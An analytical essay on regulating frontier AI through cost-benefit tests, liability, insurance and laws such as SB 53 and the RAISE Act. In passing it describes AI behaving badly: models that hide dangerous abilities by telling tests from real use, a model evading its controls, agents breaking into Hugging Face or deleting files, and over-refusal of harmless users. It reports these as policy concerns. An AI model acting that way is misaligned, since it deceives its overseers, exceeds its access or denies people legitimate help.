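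Equal weighing makes the best use of money if the estimates are right, and it suits common, measurable harms such as fraud. Its weakness is that it treats overestimating and underestimating the danger as equally bad. A regulator that wrongly requires broad monitoring costs society some money each year, but one that wrongly rejects it could allow an irreversible disaster.

The British test dates from a 1949 case about a coal mine. The court's judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, weighs the risk against the "money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. To leave out a precaution, the owner has to show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so in doubtful cases the owner must take the precaution. This would suit AI because the developer usually knows more than the regulator about both the model and the cost of safeguards.

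There is no fixed formula for "grossly". One rule of thumb limits costs to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and to between two and ten times for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300. With a factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

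British inspectors count only the company's own costs, which could be a problem if a regulator copied their test for AI. Suppose broad monitoring also led to wrongful refusals that cost users $2 billion a year. Under equal weighing, the cost would rise from $1 billion to $3 billion, but under the British test it would stay at $1 billion. A developer could then comply by blocking far too much, leaving its users to bear the losses. An AI version of the test should include those losses.

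A precautionary approach doesn't require an estimate of the chance of disaster, which is useful when the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 40. But someone still has to decide where to put the threshold and whether a model has crossed it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. The approach can also waste money, as in the table, where it requires weaker monitoring that costs 20 times as much as the harm it prevents. A sensible version would require a stated level of protection and let the developer choose the cheapest way to reach it.

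A regulator can combine these rules. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a scheme with two limits on risk. A developer may not proceed if the risk is above the upper limit, whatever the benefits, and needs no further safeguards if it is below the lower one. If the risk is between the two, the developer must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE similarly does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice.

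### Objections to putting numbers on catastrophe

Any decision about a safeguard assumes something about how much it reduces risk, even if no one writes down a number. A government that rejects a $1 billion safeguard against a $1 trillion loss is acting as if the safeguard would cut the yearly chance of that loss by less than 0.1 percentage points. Many people object that such probabilities are invented. No one knows enough about AI disasters to support a figure as precise as 0.04 percentage points, and a company or an official can choose the figure that gives the answer they want. Even so, it is better to state the assumption so that others can challenge it.

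*Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that analysts may never have thought of the disaster that eventually happens. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios while a separate group, working like insurance underwriters, estimates how likely and how costly each would be. Keeping the groups apart should make the estimators less likely to overrate a scenario's probability because it is vivid, but the writers may still fail to think of the disaster that happens.

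A very large loss can also dominate the calculation. If AI killed eight billion people and each life were worth $10 million, the loss would be $80,000 trillion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year would then be worth its cost if it cut the yearly chance of that loss by just one in 80 million. Almost any proposal could pass that test, even a useless one, if someone argued for it persuasively.

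One remedy is to compare safeguards with each other instead of with doing nothing. In the table, the efficient classifier costs $2.5 million for each thousandth of a percentage point it removes from the yearly chance of disaster, while broad monitoring costs $25 million. The classifier is the better buy whether the loss is $1 trillion or $80,000 trillion. A regulator should also ask for evidence that a safeguard works in tests. Because a tiny increase in the chance of an enormous loss matters as much as an equally small decrease, the regulator should also consider whether the safeguard could make a disaster more likely, for example by helping a less careful rival take the lead.

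Some of the harms a safeguard causes cannot be priced. Suppose a monitoring rule would prevent $1.2 billion of harm and cost $1 billion, but would also lead reviewers to read the private messages of a million harmless people. The regulator can still calculate how much harm the intrusion would have to do to outweigh the rule's benefit. The rule prevents $200 million more harm than it costs, so it is worthwhile only if the average intrusion does less than $200 of harm. Some people would sell a week of their chatbot conversations for $200, but others would refuse any sum because they regard privacy as a right that should not be traded.

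The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but a legislature can settle it beforehand. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as an argument against a duty that Parliament has put into law. A privacy law could similarly ban certain kinds of monitoring and leave the regulator to compare the rest.

### Making a rule that can improve

A regulator that must act before the evidence is complete can write a rule that is easy to correct. One way is to require results instead of methods. The rule could limit the share of dangerous requests that a system misses in outside tests and the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Developers could then adopt cheaper methods, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. No one can count the catastrophes that a safeguard has prevented, so these tests measure protection only indirectly. Testers would need to change their attacks regularly, or developers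 would learn to pass the tests without making their systems safer.

The duties should also grow with a model's abilities. A model that can barely explain school chemistry needs less protection than one that can guide a beginner through a laboratory. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests basing capability thresholds on risk. A government would decide how much added risk it can accept, and experts would estimate which abilities would take a model past that level. If a new trial changed the experts' estimate, the capability threshold could move without a new argument about how much risk the public should tolerate.

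Better data on costs and benefits can be worth a great deal. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and is equally likely to prevent $400 million or $3 billion of harm a year. The expected benefit is $1.7 billion, so the regulator should require the safeguard, for an expected net gain of $700 million a year. If a study could first show which figure was right, the regulator would require the safeguard only if it prevented $3 billion of harm. The expected net gain would rise to $1 billion a year, so the study would be worth up to $300 million for each year the rule was in force. A regulator could therefore justify paying for much larger laboratory trials and requiring developers to report overheads, wrongful refusals and serious incidents in a common format.

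Review dates let policymakers act on the data. Hong and colleagues argue that policy on biological risks has to adapt as people test newer models. Their trial finished in August 2025 and its results were published six months later, so a fixed yearly review could easily rely on results from models that few people still use. Some findings should therefore trigger a review immediately. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the trial's results. They also predicted that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. A regulator could announce in advance that a result of that size would trigger stricter safeguards.

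The rule should also state what happens if the regulator misses a review date. Safeguards against a catastrophe should stay in force until someone has examined the evidence, because letting them lapse by accident could do far more harm than keeping them too long. It makes more sense to let a filter against minor harms lapse, since it would otherwise go on blocking useful work just because nobody had reviewed it.

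## Can liability and insurance make safety pay?

A court can assess harm after it happens instead of having to estimate it in advance, as a regulator does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had misdescribed its bereavement fares. The tribunal did not need to forecast how often chatbots make such mistakes, and its order shifted the loss to the airline, which could prevent similar mistakes.

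Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, could do the same for much larger accidents. In the earlier example, an accident cost the developer $10 billion and society $100 billion, so the developer spent $23 million a year on safety instead of the $46 million society would want. If the developer expected to pay the full $100 billion, it would spend $46 million.

### Negligence and strict liability

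Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts use negligence for most accidents and strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for some defective products.

If a court can see everything a company does, negligence and strict liability lead to the same safety spending. Suppose the court treats $46 million a year as reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer that spends less faces at least $56 million a year in safety spending and expected damages, so it spends the $46 million. Under strict liability, it also spends $46 million because it expects to pay for all the harm.

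Negligence and strict liability give developers different incentives when a court can't see some of the precautions. Suppose standard tests cost $20 million a year and prevent $50 million of harm, while spending $5 million of engineers' time on following up odd results would prevent another $15 million. A judge can read the test reports but can hardly tell how carefully the engineers followed up. Under negligence, the developer pays for the tests and skips the follow-up, since a court would find it careful either way. Under strict liability, it pays for both, because each saves it more in damages than it costs.

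Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a model at all. If a carefully tested model would earn $10 million a year but still cause $15 million of harm, the developer could release it under a negligence rule and pay nothing for the harm, while strict liability would make the release unprofitable. But withholding the model would be a mistake if users gained another $20 million that the developer couldn't charge them for. The developer might still withhold it, because it would pay for all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit.

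Negligence is also hard to apply in a new field, because a jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that AI's norms are still too undeveloped for courts to rely on existing law. The law professor Weil (2025) defends liability against this view in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier's point is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability, under which the jury need not decide how careful the developer should have been, though it must still decide whether the model caused the harm.

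But negligence can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm and the developer can lose at most $50 billion. Under strict liability, it spends $39 million a year on precautions. Under negligence, it owes nothing if it meets the standard of $46 million a year. Falling short would cost it at least $49 million a year in precautions and expected losses, so it meets the standard. This works only if the court can tell what precautions the company took and the company has enough to lose. If this developer had less than about $37 billion to lose, it would spend less than the standard and risk liability.

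### Where lawsuits fail

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have an advantage when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, because liability leaves each company to find the cheapest precaution. They can also cost less to administer, since courts deal only with harm that has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise every company. Regulation does better when companies cannot pay for the harm they might cause, or when they are likely to escape a lawsuit.

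AI developers know more about their models than any regulator, although they often discover what a model can do only after training it. Their main advantage over victims is that many harms are hard to trace. If victims can prove who was responsible in only one case out of ten, courts would have to award damages of ten times the harm to give the developer the right incentive, and they rarely award anything close to that.

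LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that when a criminal uses a model to cause harm, courts may treat the criminal's act as an intervening cause, which would relieve the developer of liability. It proposes strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to an attack on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. That would remove this legal obstacle, but investigators would still have to find out which model the attacker used, and the developer may have deleted the conversation.

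Some harms are also simply too large. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and money cannot compensate the dead.

### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for such a disaster in advance. When a model causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation to reflect the larger risk.

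Suppose a model's tendency to evade its controls has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year. If the developer had to pay an extra $10 billion after the smaller accident, its expected yearly payments would rise by the same amount. The developer would then have a reason to fix the problem, even though it could never pay for the disaster.

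The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. The right award is $1 billion if the true chance of disaster was 0.001%, and $100 billion if it was 0.1%. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can easily differ by a factor of 100, and a jury that has just heard about a frightening near miss is poorly equipped to choose among them.

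American law is also a serious barrier. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil wants them to drop that condition. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million here, less than 5% of the $10 billion needed. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents coming first, because a danger that gives no warning would never reach a court.

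### How an insurer could make a developer safer

A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers know this and have ways of making their customers more careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though other organisations paid for the research.

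The textbook case for compulsory insurance is a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay full damages. For example, a start-up worth $1 billion might have a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the start-up can lose only its $1 billion, so the safeguard saves it an expected $2.5 million a year and isn't worth buying. If the law requires $20 billion of cover, a fair premium is $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so the start-up buys the safeguard because it saves $50 million a year in premiums.

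The law has to require AI developers to buy liability insurance, because a company has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay. A start-up that could not afford the premium would have to merge, close or give up the dangerous work. That protects the public, but it also helps the largest developers keep out competitors.

The example depends on the insurer noticing the safeguard and lowering the premium. Car insurers can set premiums using long records of crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Insurers have dealt with missing records before by modelling causes, such as the physics of a hurricane or the spread of a disease. Trout finds that insurers can generally price a danger they know about, even when its probability is uncertain, but struggle with dangers nobody has thought of.

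An insurer can also require the company to pay the first part of any loss, make cover depend on particular safeguards, inspect the company during the year and refuse a claim if it broke the terms. American car insurers went further by funding crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did and lobbying for compulsory airbags.

Some evidence suggests that insurance can encourage safety. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. Research on environmental damage also finds that companies with too little to lose take less care, and that compulsory insurance can improve their behaviour.

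Insurers have also failed to reduce harm, especially where avoiding blame was cheaper. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information after a breach, and some insurers covering claims by employees coached employers more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating staff well. An AI insurer could similarly advise a developer to stop recording its engineers' concerns. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has less reason to avoid creating records that could be used to prove negligence.

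### Can the largest developers pay?

Trout concluded that the largest AI developers were mostly not judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, despite expecting to find that developers were. Trout tested whether they could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

| Company | Could it pay $20 billion? (2025 finances) |
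|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes, with net assets in the hundreds of billions |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Uncertain; it would depend on raising new money |
| xAI | More likely than the other start-ups, given its chips and Elon Musk's wealth |
| Mistral, Cohere and other small developers | Probably not |

The developers that were uncertain cases have probably become financially stronger since then. Trout put OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at $13 billion, and OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although it was still losing money. But the finding applies only to losses of about $20 billion. For the $1 trillion disasters that worry people most, nearly every developer is judgment-proof, and so is the insurance industry, because all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital to cover every kind of risk.

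If the big developers can pay for a $20 billion accident and still neglect the danger, something other than a lack of money must be distorting their choices. Trout suspects that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. In a race for market share, falling behind seems a more immediate threat than a rare accident. Start-up founders also tend to be unusually optimistic, and the developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the risk.

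Even a sensible, wealthy company has other reasons to under-invest in safety. A developer that pays for basic safety research shares the benefit with rivals who read the results. It may expect the government to pay for part of the emergency response after a disaster. One developer's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged that of American nuclear power. Each company can therefore benefit from its competitors' caution while taking less care itself.

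An insurer could help with these problems because it earns money by paying attention to rare losses. A single insurer that covered several developers would also keep more of the benefit of any safety research it funded. The premium alone may not change developers' behavior much, though. If $20 billion of cover cost 1% a year, the premium would be $200 million, or about 0.5% of OpenAI's recent annualized revenue. The insurer's power to refuse cover matters far more, provided that the law bars uninsured developers from operating.

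Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate, covering catastrophes that harm people other than customers. It would encourage one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by the companies it covers), and ban pure captives (insurers owned by the single company they cover), because these leave the risk with the developer. But a near-monopoly's mistakes would affect every developer at once, and a mutual owned by a few rivals might be slow to deny one of them cover.

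### What insurers cover now

Developers already buy several kinds of insurance. A technology errors policy may pay when a negligently built agent introduces a bug or makes a bad transaction. A general liability policy may pay if AI inside a physical product injures someone, and a few cyber policies may cover a security hole that an agent created. These policies seldom mention AI, but courts tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, so brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by late 2025.

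Trout reports that insurers were adding more exclusions for AI as losses grew, including new standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Meanwhile, start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re were selling AI-specific cover for small and medium-sized accidents to customers.

Standard insurance policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the total payment for any single error, so a policy with a $5 million limit pays no more than that even if one error leads to 50 lawsuits. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against the worst accidents AI could cause, so insurers have had little reason to inspect developers for these risks.

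### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power faced the same gap in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover a large reactor accident in full. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to buy insurance but caps their liability. Each American site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the operators of every reactor in the country contribute, up to about $160 million for each reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that.

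The cap made private nuclear power possible, but it is also a subsidy. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the operators would pay only $16 billion and others would bear the rest. The same arrangement would raise much less for AI because there are few frontier developers. Five companies contributing $160 million each would add $800 million. To reach $16 billion, each would have to promise more than $3 billion.

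The owners of Three Mile Island had compulsory liability insurance, but it did not prevent the accident there. The shared layer of cover that Congress added in 1975 did not lead operators to supervise one another either. They would have to pay into it only after an accident, and they did not organise seriously until Three Mile Island. The industry then created an inspection body and a mutual insurer, which sells policies only to members of the inspection body and uses that body's findings to set premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation, backed by a government regulator that can revoke licences.

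Trout has argued elsewhere for a similar bargain for a narrow class of AI catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable, and its liability would be strict but limited in amount. Victims would have a simpler claim, and the insurer would have a risk it could price. The limit would have to be high, though, or the developer would again have too little to lose to care about preventing harm.

### The contest over the rules in 2026

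On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products play a part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state. The proposal would cover companies that own, control or distribute the product, including those with practical control over its design, training or safety settings. The legislature cannot consider the plan before March unless it holds a special session.

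Florida was already pursuing OpenAI under existing law. In April, the state opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while failing to address internal warnings. In a statement published in MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), Uthmeier argued for the new law on the grounds that the company behind such a product "is not a bystander".

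Criminal penalties would address one weakness of lawsuits, since a prosecutor can act even when no victim has the money or evidence to sue. A threat to suspend sales also works against a company that could not pay a large fine. But the effect depends on what "participates" means, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office had not released the full text. If one in ten million answers about door locks helps a burglar, and each burglary brings a $1 million fine, the expected fine is ten cents an answer, which may exceed what the developer earns from it. The developer would then refuse all ten million people. A law that punished only companies that ignored a known danger would prevent many of these refusals.

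*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible breaches of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The commission can act against deceptive promises without waiting for a victim to sue, which gives companies a reason to keep the safety promises they publish, but also a reason to promise less.

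The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so they must pay for harm from defects without proof of negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

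The directive still leaves large gaps. It covers injury, damage to private property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so the victim of an AI-assisted romance scam could not use it to recover stolen savings. A manufacturer can also usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be a broad defence for a frontier developer. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

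### Should obeying the rules protect a company?

As governments write safety rules, developers want to know whether following them will protect them in court. Lawyers call such protection a safe harbour.

Dario Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He favors a negligence standard, which would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability alone is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Amodei's position is more credible because it could cost his own company, Anthropic, money, although strict liability would cost it more.

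The case for shielding AI developers from liability starts with history. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that America has governed other foundational technologies, such as railways, through federal standards while removing or severely limiting their providers' liability for what others do with them. For example, a power company is not liable when a burglar uses an electric drill. These companies are still responsible for their own misconduct and for breaking other laws, so the protection is narrower than it may sound.

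A safe harbour would also make costs more predictable. Without one, a developer could follow every rule and still lose in court because jurors judged its decisions with hindsight. That uncertainty makes insurance harder to price and may discourage a cautious company more than a reckless one.

But a full safe harbour leaves a company with no legal reason to do more than the rule requires. Suppose a rule requires $30 million of safeguards, and a developer discovers a danger the rule doesn't cover. Fixing it would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of harm. If compliance guarantees protection from liability, the fix saves the developer nothing in court. Shavell made the same objection in 1984, arguing that regulators know too little about each company for their requirements to be enough in every case. The objection is especially strong for AI, where a rule can be out of date within months.

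The comparison with electricity is also weaker for AI because a developer can screen requests and refuse some of them, while a power company cannot tell what its customers do with the power. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are about what OpenAI should have done with information about how a customer was using its model.

A compromise is to treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care that a victim can rebut, for example by showing that the company knew of a danger the rule had missed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, similarly linked a developer's liability to its own published safety plan. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Anthropic's view that this would deter harm by clarifying the standard of care. Some proposals would instead give legal protection to developers certified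 by an outside body, so the public's protection would depend on how well that body judges safety.

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

### Which harms liability handles well

Liability can protect strangers as well as customers, provided that they can identify the company and it can pay.

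| Harm | Can victims identify the company? | Can it pay? | How well liability works |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office agent deletes a customer's files | Yes | Yes | Well, unless the contract excludes such claims |
| A developer's agents break into another company during testing | Usually, once someone investigates | Usually | Well |
| Bad tax advice costs a million people $50 each | Yes | Yes | Poorly, unless victims can sue as a group |
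| A swindler uses several companies' chatbots | Rarely | Yes | Poorly |
| A terrorist uses a model to help cause a $1 trillion disaster | Perhaps | No | Very poorly |

The break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the second row. The harm fell on an outsider, since Hugging Face was not buying the service that harmed it. But an ordinary lawsuit could deal with it, because Hugging Face had its own lawyers and records and OpenAI could afford to pay.

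Governments can make liability work for more of these harms. Rules on keeping records and reporting incidents would help victims trace the cause, group lawsuits would make small losses worth pursuing, and compulsory insurance would let smaller developers pay larger claims. For harms in the last row, governments need rules that apply before anyone runs the model.

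## Which shared rules would stop careful developers from losing ground?

Unlike a voluntary promise, a safety rule that binds every serious competitor can also protect a careful developer from losing business to a careless one.

### How a common rule changes the choice

Suppose a safeguard would cost each of two rival developers $200 million a year and save each $350 million a year in expected losses from accidents. A developer that adopts it alone also loses $500 million of yearly profit to its rival, because its models come out later and refuse more requests. Its total cost is then $700 million a year, more than the safeguard saves, so neither developer adopts it. If a law requires both to adopt it, customers have no reason to switch, and each developer is $150 million a year better off. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law requiring a safeguard that it would not adopt alone.

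The rule has to cover every rival that could take much of the business, though a few tiny competitors outside it do little damage. If a third developer were not covered and took $100 million of profit from each of the other two, the safeguard would cost them $300 million each, which is still less than it saves. If the third developer took $200 million from each, the other two would be better off without the rule.

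Breaking the rule also has to be a bad bet. Suppose one developer secretly drops the safeguard while its rival obeys. It saves $200 million, takes $500 million of its rival's profit and suffers $350 million more in expected accident losses, for a net gain of $350 million. A company that cares only about profit will obey if

q × (P + R) > G

where G is the gain from breaking the rule, q is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the breach, P is the penalty, and R is whatever else the company loses when the breach becomes public, such as contracts. If regulators catch one breach in four and R is zero, the penalty must exceed $1.4 billion. If they catch 70% of breaches, $500 million is enough. Better detection is often the more practical remedy, since legislators rarely approve fines in the billions. The safety accord that the White House brokered with developers in September 2026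 is only "morally binding", so P is zero and the whole deterrent is the damage to a company's reputation.

### The laws in force

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk that could spread widely through society.

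| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; models already on sale by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | All that supply the EU market; safety duties apply to systemic-risk models, which the Act presumes to include any above 10²⁵ operations |
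| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; register; pay fees for oversight | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks and secure it against theft |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
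| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both American laws became weaker before they were final. Changes to California's SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and kept risk assessments of internally used models confidential, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. In November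 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but not those for general-purpose models.

The American laws set a common minimum for disclosure but let each developer choose its own level of safety. The penalty clause of SB 53, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), covers a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a forbidden false statement, or breaks its own framework. *Introducing SB53.info*, a post announcing an annotated copy of the law, notes that most frontier developers had already published safety policies that nobody could enforce. California can now enforce them. But a company can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little, and if a promise proves too expensive, it can publish a weaker framework along with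 its reasons. Anthropic could still have rewritten its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* if SB 53 had applied to it.

The fines are also tiny next to the gains at stake. A $1 million fine would not outweigh a $350 million gain even if detection were certain. The EU's fines are much closer to the right size. A developer with $40 billion of yearly revenue, about OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, could be fined $1.2 billion, which would deter the breach in the example if regulators had at least a 30% chance of catching it. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, which could cost more than the fine.

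The state laws therefore depend mainly on R. A developer that has to admit publicly that it broke its own safety policy may lose customers and face lawsuits in which the admission is evidence. This deters failures that customers care about. But R is probably small for a lapse in monitoring a model that only the company's own staff use, and outsiders may never hear of the lapse.

New York now has more ways to find such lapses. Its financial regulator has a dedicated AI office, which opened a registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has happened or have enough facts to reasonably believe so. The penalty for not filing the required disclosure is much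 weaker. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) puts it at $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, so staying off the register for a year could cost a company $365,000 plus those fees.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way of collecting evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so under the law they design the safeguards and the state can check what they report. The paper describes SB 53 as a first step, and says that California still needs more capable assessors, better incident reports and a way to deal with AI that automates AI research. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both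 papers argue persuasively for beginning with disclosure, but neither shows that disclosure will stop a careful developer from losing ground, since a rival can disclose that it does less and go on doing less.

### What do the laws cost to obey?

Good estimates of compliance costs are scarce. The best-known official figure is the European Commission's 2021 estimate that meeting the AI Act's requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. That estimate covered products such as hiring software and was made before the EU had added any duties for general-purpose models, so it is of almost no use here.

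*Introducing SB53.info* expects SB 53 to require nothing qualitatively new of most frontier developers on safety policies. That suggests compliance would cost little, though this is one analyst's judgement, not an audit. Even if a developer needed ten more people to write reports and answer regulators, which is a generous guess, at $400,000 each it would spend $4 million a year, or 0.01% of $40 billion in revenue.

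A rule that required a particular safeguard could cost far more than the present laws do, as with the $1 billion a year for monitoring in the earlier example. Legislators can therefore learn very little from the cost of the present laws about what a law that set a minimum level of protection would cost.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed going beyond disclosure. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants federal law to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under these principles, the government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

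The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei suggests a waiting period, a fixed time between finishing a model and using it for a given purpose. A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a shorter version that covers the first 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the wait could grow.

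A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the next model needs an amount of research that would take unaided staff six months. With the old model's help they work twice as fast as they would alone, and with the new one three times as fast. Using the new model at once, they finish in two months. If they must use the old one for the first 75 days, they finish in about 85 days, which is 25 days later. In general

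delay = w × (1 − v₁/v₂)

where w is the waiting period, v₁ is the speed of research with the old model and v₂ is the speed with the new one. (This assumes that the wait ends before the research does.) If the new model is hardly better for research, the rule costs almost nothing. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 90% of the wait. The rule therefore slows a developer most when self-improvement is fastest, and nobody has to define the exact point at which it becomes dangerous.

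The rule is also fairly cheap for the developer, which could sell the new model to customers during the wait. But those sales create a loophole when only one company waits. If Anthropic released a model on the first day, a rival could use it for research that Anthropic had forbidden its own staff to do. A law would have to cover any frontier developer's use of the model, and regulators would need to see what research departments were doing to enforce it.

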